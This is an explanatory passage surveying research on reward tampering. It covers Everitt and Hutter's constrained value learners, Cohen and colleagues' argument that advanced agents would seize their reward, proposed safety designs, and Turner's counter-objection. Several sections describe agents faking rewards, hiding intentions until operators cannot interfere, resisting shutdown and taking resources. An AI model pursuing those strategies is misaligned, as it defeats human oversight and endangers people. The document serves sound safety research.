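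The approach therefore requires prior knowledge of the world. A designer can supply a complete model of chess in advance, but not of the physical world. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write usable specifications, though he leaves the problem of matching them to the agent's model to research on recognizing people and objects. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. Hibbard replies that using reward also requires an assumption, that the environment contains a signal that accurately tells the agent what to do. This is a fair reply, but the assumption behind reward is easier to meet, because a person can press a reward button without knowing how the agent represents a clean room. Everitt and Hutter warn that if the agent's model is a neural network its designers can't read, writing a good utility function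 over its states may be very hard.

A specification can also match the wrong thing, because cameras and reward sensors are part of the world too. Everitt and Hutter show this with a utility function that is defined over states but equals whatever reward the agent's sensor reports in that state:

$$u^{\text{RL}}(s)=d_s(u'(s))$$

Here *u*′(*s*) is the reward sent in state *s*, and $d_s$ is whatever the sensor does to that reward before the agent receives it. An agent with this utility function does best in a state where the sensor always reports 1, so it wireheads even though its goal is a state of the world. To rule this out, Everitt and Hutter require that utility depend only on the "inner state," which is everything except the tampering. They prove that such an agent has no direct incentive to delude itself. The proof takes only three lines because the condition already assumes nearly everything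 it needs. The designer still has to separate the sensor from the rest of the world.

They tentatively suggest getting around this with a utility function that applies the same rule to every small patch of the agent's representation and adds up the results. If the sensor takes up only a few patches, tampering with it can change the total only slightly. But this requires the representation to be laid out like the real world. It also requires the designer to care about all parts of that world about equally, which isn't true of someone who wants one particular room cleaned.

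### Letting the agent learn its goal

Dewey's second proposal, the value learner, spares the designer from writing the utility function. The agent has a pool of candidate functions and treats its history as evidence about which one is right:

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

This formula differs from his first only in replacing the single *U* with an average over candidates, each weighted by its probability given the whole history *h*. The designer has to supply the candidates and a rule for what counts as evidence. The sandwich-delivering drone in *Value learners and wireheading* is an agent of this kind. If home and work are equally likely to be the right destination, delivering at once has an expected utility of 0.5. Asking first and then delivering to the right place has a utility of 1, so the drone has a reason to ask.

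The same formula can give the agent an incentive to corrupt the evidence. It scores each future using the beliefs the agent would have at the end of it, so a future can score well if it makes an easy goal look like the right one. Everitt and Hutter demonstrate this with a value reinforcement learner, their term for an agent that uses reward as its evidence. A person with the true utility function observes the state of the world and sends a reward equal to that state's utility, and the agent eliminates every candidate utility function that would have produced a different reward.

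In their example, a chess agent can bring about a neutral state or lose the game. It has two candidate utility functions. Both give the neutral state 0, but the first, with probability 2/3, gives a loss −1, and the second, with probability 1/3, gives it +1. By the agent's current beliefs, losing has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it should choose the neutral state. But if it loses and also sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, it becomes certain that the second function is the true one, because only that function gives a loss +1. The loss then has a utility of 1 by the agent's new beliefs, so the agent loses on purpose and fakes the reward.

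The same result holds beyond the example. If the agent receives a reward *r* in some state, every surviving candidate utility function assigns that state a utility of exactly *r*. Their average is then *r* too, so the agent ranks its actions just as a reward maximizer would. Everitt and Hutter prove this for every unconstrained value reinforcement learner in their model, so treating reward as evidence about utility doesn't by itself change how these agents rank actions.

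Their solution is to restrict which actions the agent may consider. The agent has two ways to predict its reward in a state. Its model of the world, *B*, predicts the number its sensor will report, tampering included. Its beliefs about the goal, *C*, predict the number that the person's utility function would assign. An action is allowed only if the two predictions agree in every state it might lead to:

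$$B(s\mid a)>0\;\Longrightarrow\;B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r$$

If the chess agent loses honestly, *B* and *C* both assign a probability of 1/3 to a reward of 1. If it fakes the reward, *B* assigns that reward a probability of 100% while *C* still assigns it 1/3, so the constraint excludes the action. The agent doesn't need to be told which actions count as tampering, because it can identify them by the disagreement between its own predictions.

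Everitt and Hutter then prove that the value of any allowed action reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The reward no longer appears in this formula. The agent judges each state by its present beliefs about the goal, so it can't raise the value of an action by planning to change those beliefs in a convenient direction. This follows a principle that Armstrong calls conservation of expected ethics, which requires an agent's expected future belief about its goal to equal its present belief. The agent can still learn from what it observes, just as seeing milk in the fridge should change a person's belief about whether there is any, though deciding to look should not. Everitt and Hutter compare self-delusion to opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

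An agent that maximized the final formula directly and updated *C* after each reward would be simpler, but its goal would change slightly at every step, so it would resist learning for the same reason that a realistic agent resists correction. The constrained agent avoids this because it aims at the utility function it will believe in after seeing the evidence.

The result requires that at least one allowed action exist and that *B* and *C* agree whenever the sensor is intact. Everitt and Hutter also assume that sensors stay intact unless the agent deliberately interferes with them, which lets the agent treat the rewards it receives as true ones. This assumption seems reasonable for a chess program, but less so for a robot whose camera gets dusty.

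The second of these conditions is the hardest to guarantee. One approach is to find a few states in which the sensor is certainly intact and infer the agent's beliefs about the goal from its reward predictions there. Everitt and Hutter tried this in a small simulation with 20 states, 10 candidate utility functions and 7 possible rewards, and two well-chosen states were enough to recover the beliefs. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with a fake reward of 3, the maximum. The constrained agent chose only among allowed actions, and under most settings all of these left the sensor intact. This confirms that the mathematics works when the pool of candidate functions is small and contains the right one. A learned model of the real world would probably give at best an approximate match between *B* and *C*, and whether that would be good enough is an open question.

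The constraint also doesn't rule out all tampering. In the neutral chess state, both candidates predict a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test. The agent gains nothing by jamming the sensor, but the constraint doesn't prevent it from doing so by accident. The theorem covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Over a longer life, early tampering could affect what the agent learns later, and Everitt and Hutter leave that case to future work. Agents that learn goals from people's behavior or advice have the same motive to corrupt their evidence, and Everitt and Hutter expect the same approach to apply to them.

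The candidate utility functions may include $u^{\text{RL}}$, which defines utility as whatever reward the sensor reports. No reward can rule out $u^{\text{RL}}$, because it is consistent with every reward the agent could receive, honest or faked. Everitt and Hutter suggest that its prior probability may be too low to ever give the agent an incentive to tamper, but they do not prove this.

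## The argument that an agent learning its goal from reward will still seize the reward

Hutter later co-wrote a paper that casts doubt on the hope that $u^{\text{RL}}$ would start out too improbable to matter. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that must learn its goal from its observations. They argue that no observation can refute the idea that the goal was the reward all along, and that this gives the agent an incentive to intervene in its own reward. Unlike the delusion box argument, theirs starts with an agent that doesn't yet know whether its goal is the reward signal.

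### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

The thought experiment gives the designers a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Michael Cohen explains that the box removes the problem of measuring what people value, so whatever still goes wrong must have another cause. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

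The agent has to learn from experience how its actions change that reward, because nobody can give it a complete model of the real world. Cohen also doubts that designers could just type in "make the world better". He has seen no convincing way to turn a sentence into a rule for choosing actions that does what the writer meant, though he doesn't claim it is impossible.

Two hypotheses then fit the agent's history equally well. According to the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. According to the proximal hypothesis, it equals the number the camera sees. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so the two numbers have always agreed. (Further hypotheses fit as well, such as one in which the reward is whatever number travels down a certain wire.)

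The agent can separate the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.7 and the sheet has a 1 written on it. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.7, and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, which rules out the distal hypothesis. This result is guaranteed because the designers built the system to use whatever number the camera reads as the reward. After the test, an agent that maximizes reward will try to keep a 1 in front of the camera, whatever number the box shows.

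One of the interviewers suggested holding up sheets of paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message also has to reach the agent somehow, perhaps through a button. The proximal hypothesis can then be revised to "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is a little more complicated. Cohen thinks enough measures like this might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like someone to find out.

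### The six assumptions

Cohen needs six assumptions to conclude that this ambiguity leads to a catastrophe. They concern only "sufficiently advanced" agents, by which he means agents that could take over the world if they tried.

| | Assumption | Reason Cohen gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | A therapist has to guess what lies behind a patient's depression, and an agent could hardly do better without guessing as well |
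| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and weighs the costs and benefits of learning | It is hard to act very competently while choosing badly what to find out |
| 3 | It has no large bias against the proximal hypothesis from the start | An agent that works in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the hypothesis adds little complexity |
| 4 | Testing the two hypotheses costs little | A brilliant agent with many options can usually think of a cheap experiment |
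| 5 | If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it | Anyone who says that no possible plan would work has to show why |
| 6 | It can beat a weaker player at any game that can be won | This is close to what "advanced" means |

The first assumption covers hypotheses about where reward comes from. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game finding out what scores points. He makes a similar point about an agent trained in games where a star always sits at the right-hand edge of the screen. The agent may have learned to reach the star or merely to go right. When the star moves, a capable agent tries whichever goal seems more likely and uses the reward it gets to correct itself. An agent that stays committed to the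 wrong goal is less capable. The agent can correct itself this way only if it still receives rewards after training.

Cohen concedes that the third assumption fails for some agents. If an agent has only ever seen chessboards, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one that includes the Earth, a computer on it, and a memory cell that records wins. The agent would also find it hard to test the more complicated hypothesis by moving pawns. Cohen expects this protection to disappear as agents improve. At present, people choose small, artificial problems whose solutions are useful in the real world, such as those given to the protein-structure program AlphaFold. A very advanced agent could find such problems better than people can, so its owners would have little reason to keep it in an artificial world.

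The fifth assumption is a rule of thumb about the burden of proof. Cohen's best evidence for it concerns an agent that can only produce text. He cites a role-playing experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI and asked people for more access to the outside world. Two out of three agreed, although they had been sure that nothing he said would sway them.

### What a test is worth

An agent doesn't have to find the proximal hypothesis likely before testing it. Suppose honest work pays 0.7 per step for 1,000 steps, a total of 700. A test takes one step, for which the agent earns nothing. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can then give itself 1 per step for the other 999. If it is false, the agent goes back to work. With a prior probability of 5% for the proximal hypothesis, testing is worth

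$$0.05\times 999+0.95\times 999\times 0.7\approx 714.$$

Testing is therefore better than working, even though the agent is 95% sure that it will learn nothing useful. In general, with a prior *p* and a horizon of *n* steps, testing pays if

$$0.3\,p\,(n-1)>0.7.$$

For 1,000 steps, the break-even prior is about 0.23%. With *p* fixed at 5%, testing becomes worthwhile at a horizon of 48 steps. An agent that cares about only two steps never tests, because it would get 1.4 by working and at most 1 by testing, even if it were certain of the proximal hypothesis. Myopia, in the sense of caring only about the near future, therefore blocks the argument, but only if the test takes time away from work. If a sheet of paper were already in front of the camera, a myopic agent would have no reason to remove it.

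The same inequality shows how large a "large bias" has to be. In AIXI's weighting by program length, a prior of 0.23% corresponds to a proximal hypothesis nearly 9 bits longer than the distal one. With a horizon of a million steps, the agent would still run the test if the difference were nearly 19 bits, and each further doubling of the horizon adds about one more. For the chess agent, a description of the Earth and a computer could easily take hundreds of extra bits, and no realistic horizon would be long enough to offset them. Whether the agent runs the test therefore depends much more on what it already has to model than on the length of its horizon.

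### From the test to competition for energy

An agent that has settled on the proximal hypothesis needs its high reward to last. Merely taping a 1 to the camera would be a poor plan for an agent with a long horizon, because its operators would notice and switch it off. Cohen concludes that the agent would have to prevent them from intervening, and avoid alarming them until it could. It might get someone to run a second program that would keep protecting the camera even if the operators unplugged the original agent. The fifth assumption is that some such plan exists, and the first two make it likely that the agent finds it.

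The agent would still have a use for more resources after that, because a comet, for example, might hit the camera. Cohen points out that if the agent could raise its chance of a million years of perfect reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would do so. Using energy is not a drawback for the agent unless its reward makes it one. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and by the sixth assumption they lose the competition for it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the conclusion as the agent leaving no energy for growing food.

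Cohen's figures imply that this extra safety is an improvement of 9 × 10⁻⁷. If the agent would otherwise get nothing, that is worth about 0.9 years of perfect reward over a million years, or about 28 seconds over a single year. The claim that the agent would use all available energy therefore depends on an extremely long horizon with little or no discounting, a much stronger requirement than the 48-step horizon that made the test worthwhile.

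Cohen thinks other AI systems would fail to keep such an agent in check, because any guard advanced enough to be useful would also seize its own reward if it could. The more advanced agent could offer to arrange permanent perfect reward for all of them, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. The same comet defense could protect two equally matched agents. If designers gave them opposite goals, Cohen expects the balance to end as soon as either gained an advantage. These replies apply to guards that are reward-maximizers, but a guard with some other goal would have no use for the offer.

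### How much of the reward stipulation is left

It might seem that the argument derives reward-seeking from an agent's uncertainty without assuming it. Writing out what the agent maximizes shows that this is only partly true:

$$P(\text{proximal}\mid h)\,V_{\text{proximal}}+P(\text{distal}\mid h)\,V_{\text{distal}}$$

Here *h* is the history, and each *V* is the total reward that a hypothesis predicts the agent will receive from a given plan. This is AIXI's calculation with two candidate programs. The agent need not start out wanting the signal, or even have a concept of it, but it pursues whatever best predicts the reward it receives. When the box shows 0.7 and a reward of 1 arrives, the agent concludes that it was wrong about its goal and never that the reward was wrong.

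Cohen accepts this reading. He defines reward as what a reinforcement learner is to maximize, so "the agent believes that reward comes from winning at chess" and "the agent wants to win at chess" mean the same thing. He thinks the first wording is more useful because it draws attention to how strongly an agent must be biased toward chess to keep believing this.

An agent could treat reward as evidence about something else, and recognize that this evidence can be misleading. Similarly, a person who holds a match under a thermometer doesn't conclude that the room has become hotter. The agent would then have a third hypothesis, that its goal is the number on the box and that the camera reports this number correctly unless something is in the way.

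| Hypothesis | What the goal is | Reward predicted with the sheet in place | After a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal | The number the camera sees | 1 | Survives |
| Distal, with a camera that is always right | The number on the box | 0.7 | Refuted |
| Distal, with a camera that can be blocked | The number on the box | 1 | Survives |

No experiment can separate the two remaining hypotheses, because they predict the same percepts and differ only in what the percepts are for. If the agent began with 5% on the proximal hypothesis and 95% on the blockable camera, it will keep those probabilities forever. This fits the claim of Cohen and colleagues that their agent can never distinguish the message from what it refers to, and it also means the agent can't rule out the blockable camera. The difference doesn't matter to a reward-maximizer, because it counts only reward and both hypotheses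 predict the same rewards. For an agent that treats reward as evidence, the outcome depends on its prior.

Cohen also considers an agent that has stopped seeing its rewards and so cannot run the test. He thinks it should maximize the weighted average of the two goals. In the magic box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and protect it, while also working to raise the number on the box. The same rule applies to the agent with the blockable camera. If this agent gives the proximal hypothesis a 5% probability and honest work keeps the box at 0.7, honest work scores 0.7. If the agent also tapes a 1 to the camera and has another way to see the box, it scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.715, so it would tape the camera. But if securing the camera required a takeover that lowered the box to 0.3, the score would be 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335, and the agent would refuse. It would agree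 to the takeover only if it gave the proximal hypothesis a probability above about 57%. The argument therefore applies to this agent in a weaker form. The agent may tamper when doing so barely lowers the number on the box, but it has no reason to starve anyone to secure the camera.

The argument applies in full to Everitt and Hutter's unconstrained value reinforcement learner, which treats every reward as accurate. It also applies to agents that receive no numerical rewards. Cohen gives the example of an assistant that learns from hearing its user say things like "perfect, that's great". It might come to treat those sounds as its goal and interfere with what its microphone picks up.

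He thinks agents that judge the future by their current reward function don't avoid the problem either, because they would still tamper with the function's inputs. He dismisses the proposed remedy for input tampering because, he says, designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand. That objection seems hasty when applied to belief-based rewards, which use a model the agent has learned, although designers would still have to interpret that model correctly.

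### Learning a goal from what people do

In an assistance game, a person knows what she wants, and the agent has to infer her goal from her actions and help her reach it. Researchers call this inference inverse reinforcement learning. It might seem to avoid the problem, since there is no reward to seize.

Cohen told Hear This Idea that the same ambiguity arises when the agent observes a person's actions through a machine that records and transmits them. The distal hypothesis is that she acted to bring about things that are good for her. The proximal hypothesis is that she acted to make human-like actions enter the machine, which her actions also reliably did. An agent that pursued this second goal would take control of the machine to make sure that human-like actions kept arriving. Cohen allows that an agent may initially find the proximal hypothesis less plausible than its counterpart in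 the magic box example.

The argument also seems weaker here because the proximal hypothesis about behavior concerns a person's motives, whereas the one about reward concerns how a machine works and is confirmed by tampering. The agent could gather evidence against the hypothesis about behavior from the person's ordinary conduct, without tampering with anything. For example, if she turns the recorder off every night, the gaps are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that her main goal is to fill it. A more elaborate hypothesis could explain them, perhaps by adding that she also likes saving electricity, but each addition lowers its prior.

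### Which assumption each escape breaks

If the six assumptions lead to disaster, a designer can look for an agent that violates one of them. Cohen thinks this is the most promising way to find new ideas for safe AI.

| Approach | Assumption it breaks | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Testing costs little (4) | The agent can't pursue long-term goals |
| Physical boxing | A rich choice of actions makes a takeover possible (5) | Everything useful has to pass through one person |
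| Pessimism | The agent weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally (2) | It relies on a mentor to explore |
| Quantilization | The same assumption about learning (2) | It can exploit gaps in its model of human behavior |
| Imitation | None in particular, because the agent isn't maximizing anything it learns from reward | It may do no better than the people it copies |

The simplest way to avoid this outcome is to make the agent myopic, but a designer has to consider how the agent might extend its own horizon. An agent that cares about reward only until a clock runs out has a reason to break the clock. Cohen says designers should therefore ask how long it would take the agent to do that, rather than how long it would take to seize the world.

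*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* combines myopia with physical boxing in a design called Boxed Myopic AI. The person who gives the rewards is sealed in with the computer, because an AI boxed in the usual way can still talk to someone who is free to act on what it says. The agent produces only text and maximizes only the reward it receives in the current episode, before the door opens. If sensors detect a possible leak in the enclosure, the episode ends at once. The agent might still flatter or manipulate the operator for a better score, but nothing the operator does after leaving can increase the reward it maximizes. Although the agent maximizes reward only within the current episode, it can learn from all its earlier ones.

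A pessimistic agent keeps every model of the world that is reasonably consistent with its history and judges each plan by the model that predicts the lowest reward. Some model will predict low reward from covering the camera, so the agent leaves the camera alone. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it. Cohen and Hutter proposed this design in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). They explain that the agent would have an advantage over an imitator only if it significantly outperformed some mentors. They give a toy example and informal arguments that it would, but no general proof.

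*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps ordinary expected-reward planning but widens the range of rewards the agent considers possible. The agent, a variant of AIXI, receives true rewards between 0 and 1 but considers rewards as low as −*L* possible, where *L* is large. Suppose *L* is 1,000 and familiar work yields a reward of 0.9 per step. A new scheme can add at most 0.1 per step, so it is worth trying only if the chance of receiving −1,000 instead is below about 1 in 10,000. A mentor takes over if the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or lower, and mentors also do all the deliberate exploring.

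Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor at nearly all times. They also prove that its reward-maximizing part never causes a simply describable kind of event before a mentor has caused it. If "something is covering the camera" is simple enough, the agent will not be the first to cover the camera. In terms of the six assumptions, the agent still has reward as its goal, but the design seems to work by making the agent expect to lose a lot of reward if it runs the test.

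Quantilization is a compromise between imitation and maximization. A quantilizer imitates a person but chooses only from the best of what that person might do, for instance the top 10%. Cohen would consider a fraction as small as one in a trillion, provided the model of the person were exact. But in an unfamiliar situation, a model that properly accounts for its uncertainty might give a one-in-a-million chance to some strange plan merely because the evidence doesn't rule it out. A millionth of that probability is enough to fill a one-in-a-trillion quantilizer's whole selection, so it can choose the strange plan every time and become a maximizer again. To fix this, Cohen suggests an imitator that leaves such probability unassigned and asks for more demonstrations.

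He prefers plain imitation. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious mistake about what people do. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are less comfortable with imitation because people have goals, including self-preservation, and sometimes deceive each other to achieve them. A system trained on human text could learn to do the same, and act with more speed and reach than any person has. This danger doesn't depend on reward, so it would remain even for a system to which the 2022 argument doesn't apply.

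### The argument since 2022

Bengio and colleagues also restate the reward argument without the magic box. An AI that understands how reinforcement learning works may notice that each of its past successes involved a high number being written to a certain memory location. They compare the AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but, once grown into a grizzly, can take the fish from its trainer's hand. The AI would similarly have reason to overwrite the memory location, and to hide this intention until it could stop people from interfering.

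The 2022 argument was meant to explain how an agent could come to care about the reward signal rather than the box. The bear analogy skips that step, because the bear wanted fish from the beginning. Bengio and colleagues say that tampering is the uniquely rational choice for an agent that "takes reward maximization seriously", which largely restores the stipulation that the agent wants reward.

The argument has also been extended to trained agents that no longer receive any reward. Cohen's analysis of such agents suggests otherwise. He admits they show that the 2022 argument was missing an assumption, that the agent can run the test, though he keeps the original list of assumptions by assigning an impossible test infinite cost. An agent that can't run the test gets no new evidence against the distal hypothesis. It might still favor the memory location as the simplest explanation of its past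 rewards, but that preference would come from its prior rather than from the sheet-of-paper test.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the 2022 paper more briefly, as a peer-reviewed "limiting-case analysis" of an agent that intervenes in its own reward. That description seems about right, since the 2022 paper describes what a nearly perfect learner and planner guided by reward would do and leaves open how closely any real system approaches that limit.

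### Cohen's own estimates

Cohen later assigned probabilities to the six assumptions in an essay about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, given that artificial general intelligence is in use by 2070. He made every estimate more optimistic than his real view to show that even an optimistic reader should be worried. The estimates apply to extremely advanced agents whose developers are not trying to avoid the assumptions.

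| Assumption | Cohen's hopeful estimate that it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. Good hypotheses | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of these agents |
| 2. Rational choices about learning | 40% for at least 40% of them, 10% for at least 80%, 5% for at least 90% |
| 3. No large bias against the proximal hypothesis | 25% for at least 35%, 10% for at least 75%, 3% for at least 90% |
| 4. Cheap tests | 30% for at least 30%, 10% for at least 70%, 3% for at least 90% |
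| 5. A rich enough choice of actions | 15% for at least 10% |
| 6. Winning against weaker players | 5% for at least 1% |

By these estimates, the second, third and fourth assumptions are the most likely to fail. Cohen's own view is less hopeful, and he told Hear This Idea that the fourth is very likely to hold. Even if such agents often broke an assumption, one that satisfied all six could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cohen's hopeful estimate is a 10% chance that every agent breaks at least one. He adds 48% for people preventing anyone from deploying dangerous agents, by law or by force, and 3% for hardly anyone being careless enough to build them. These add up to a 61% chance of survival, which leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe.

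These figures are Cohen's personal judgments, and the total is very sensitive to them. He adds up the routes to survival as if no two could occur together, so each percentage point added to the 10% for the first assumption lowers the 39% by a point. Raising the 10% to 30% would reduce the 39% to 19%. The 10% also has to cover the chance that agents trained on reward never try to maximize it, an objection pressed by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope. Cohen rejects this objection and gives it almost no weight in his estimates.

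## The objection that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks that an agent trained on reward will probably not make reward its main goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that training uses reward to change an agent, and that the resulting agent need not want reward or even have a concept of it.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would rather get the reward that normally comes with eating pizza, without the pizza, than eat the pizza and get no reward. An agent that gets a lot of reward by doing its task doesn't count unless it also has this preference.

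### What a training update does

Turner later specified that his essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. "Model-free" means that the agent does not plan with a model of the world. Its policy is a neural network that takes in the history *h* and returns a probability for each action. In REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, the training program adjusts the network's parameters θ after an action *a*:

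$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$ is the network's probability of taking that action, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ points in the direction that raises this probability fastest. α sets the step size, and *R* is the reward that followed.

Suppose a robot with a single parameter θ bins a piece of trash with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise walks past it. It starts at θ = 0, so it bins the trash half the time. If it bins the trash and receives a reward of 1, then with α = 1 the update moves θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A reward of 2 would have moved the probability to 73%, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 50%.

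AIXI's formula includes reward in the quantity the agent maximizes each time it acts, whereas REINFORCE uses reward after the action to determine how far the parameters move. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The REINFORCE update has no term for the agent's reasons, so it strengthens whatever in the network made the action likely.

Averaged over many attempts, these updates do push the policy toward higher expected reward. Richard Ngo, commenting on the essay, therefore suggests separating the target of the training algorithm, which is reward, from the target of the policy it produces, which may be something else. Evan Hubinger replied that he and his co-authors had made much the same point three years earlier, writing that nobody knows how to train an agent that actually optimizes a specified reward function.

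Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is presumably processing trash and cans at the time, so each press strengthens tendencies like grabbing trash when it comes into view. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press it again. Turner asks why it would want that, since training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of updates. To make this clearer, he replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

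He accepts that an agent can become a reward optimizer. If a person eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought too, and enough repetitions could lead to wireheading. But he sees no special reason to expect such thoughts early in training. A robot that cleans a blue room could just as well come to act for the sake of blue walls.

Turner expects that by the time an agent understands the button, it will have a reason not to press it. An agent that cares about putting trash away can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button instead, and the trash would stay on the floor. The realistic chess agent reasons the same way when it refuses to replace its goal with an easier one.

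Turner also denies that a reward function represents what its designers value. His best example is reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide learning. A designer might reward the robot for approaching trash, even though this has no value to the designer if the robot never picks the trash up.

### The models the objection leaves alone

Turner writes that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", unless its designers give it something like a constant reward. He considers this irrelevant in practice because AIXI is explicitly a reward-maximizer and, as far as he knows, no system trained by reinforcement learning approaches AIXI as its limit. In the comments on his essay, he calls AIXI "and other hardcoded planning agents" the known exceptions to his argument, and he predicts that nobody will reach artificial general intelligence by that route.

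The objection therefore doesn't affect most of the formal results. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker still uses the delusion box, the hedonistic agent still installs a goal that anything satisfies, and Aslanides's program still heads for the blue tile, because in each case someone wrote the goal into the agent. Cohen's conclusion also holds for an agent that plans by predicted reward. Turner disputes only the inference from these agents to systems that get their goals from training.

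AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, is harder to classify because it combines a trained network with an explicit search through possible moves. Turner doesn't expect reward optimization from a search that relies on a network to evaluate positions, and he suspects that the answer depends on how much of the computation the search does. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* (2024) reports the opposite view from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The more a system chooses its actions by predicting reward, the closer it comes to Turner's exceptions, so his argument is much stronger for the methods he named than for reinforcement learning as a whole.

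### Whether training favors agents that aim at reward

Turner argues that selecting for agents that get high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who try to maximize it. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training gives no advantage to seeking reward over seeking the goal or seeking red things.

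In his comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that reward rarely matches task completion exactly. He argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. He expects training to favor the first approach over time, unless the match is perfect in practice.

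The strength of this pressure depends on how common the mismatches are. Suppose an agent that just tries to do its work earns 0.8 on each of 1,000 tasks, for a total of 800. If the grader can be fooled into giving 1 on ten of the tasks, an agent that aims at the grade earns 802. This is an advantage of a quarter of a percent, and the agent may never discover those ten opportunities during training. But suppose the grader is a person who always slightly prefers flattering answers, so that aiming at the grade earns an extra 0.01 on every task. The total is then 810, and the advantage is present throughout training. Lukas Finnveden makes this point about training on human ratings, where an agent can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like most.

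Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a reinforcement learner, replied that training doesn't always select the policy that earns the most reward. Regularization, which makes training favor some kinds of network, could preserve a policy that earns slightly less reward. An agent may also never have the experiences that would change its goal. Designers don't want an agent to try dropping an anvil on its own head, for example, and an agent that already cares about its task might avoid the reward button just as deliberately.

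Turner endorsed a story in which an agent learns to be honest before it realizes that tricking people would earn more approval. The agent foresees that a successful trick would make it want to trick people again, so it avoids trying one. Daniel Filan doubts the story, because training in a complicated environment should also reinforce trying new things in case they turn out well. Turner thinks a capable agent would refine that habit and avoid experiments that might corrupt its values. He notes that people can be curious about mathematics without being at all curious about a life of crime.

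Cohen has a stronger reply to the argument from exploration. On Hear This Idea, he pointed out that a training algorithm with a learned model of the world can improve a policy using imagined situations. Evolution hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, but such an algorithm could test a policy in an imagined world that contains them. An agent's reluctance to press the real button would then be little protection, since the algorithm could work out the consequences without a real press. This reply applies only to training methods that use such a model, and Turner limited his claim to model-free methods.

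Wei Dai, another commenter on Turner's essay, described how a policy might come to pursue reward if its designers also gave it the reward as an input. A curious agent notices a number that changes with its behavior and considers trying to raise it. Even if it decides not to, a small change to its parameters would reverse the decision and increase its expected reward. Pope answered that a policy-gradient algorithm can't look ahead to find that change. If the agent never tries to raise the number, no reward reinforces doing so.

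Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, thought Pope's answer was too quick. If the network already has a component that controls how much weight it gives the number, he expected ordinary updates to strengthen that component. Turner replied that simpler habits learned earlier may already be earning the reward, leaving little for the updates to improve, but he conceded that he was very uncertain about this case. Neither side can settle the disagreement from the update formula alone, because the outcome depends on what the network has learned by then.

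### An agent in an unfamiliar video game

Cohen looked for a task in which an agent can't succeed through old habits. In the one he described, the agent has to watch its reward for a while to learn what produces it before it can collect much. He asked his opponents on Twitter whether every successful policy for such a task must consider different explanations of where reward comes from and then choose the actions with the highest predicted reward, and they said no.

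He gave his series of new video games as an example. He asked what an agent is doing when it plays the first round of a new game competently, if not testing ideas about where the reward comes from.

The reply, apparently from Pope, was that it does what people do. People come to games with expectations about what counts as success and how to make progress, and they adjust them to each game.

Cohen answered that the two descriptions are of the same behavior. If reward is the measure of success, learning what causes success and doing it is the same as learning what causes reward and doing it. Both sides describe an agent that treats reward as evidence, experiments to learn where it comes from, and acts on what it learns, which Cohen called deliberate reward optimization. He added that an agent that had found this strategy effective in new games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would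 find that it works there too. His opponents had not responded when he wrote up the exchange, and he could not think of a valid reply.

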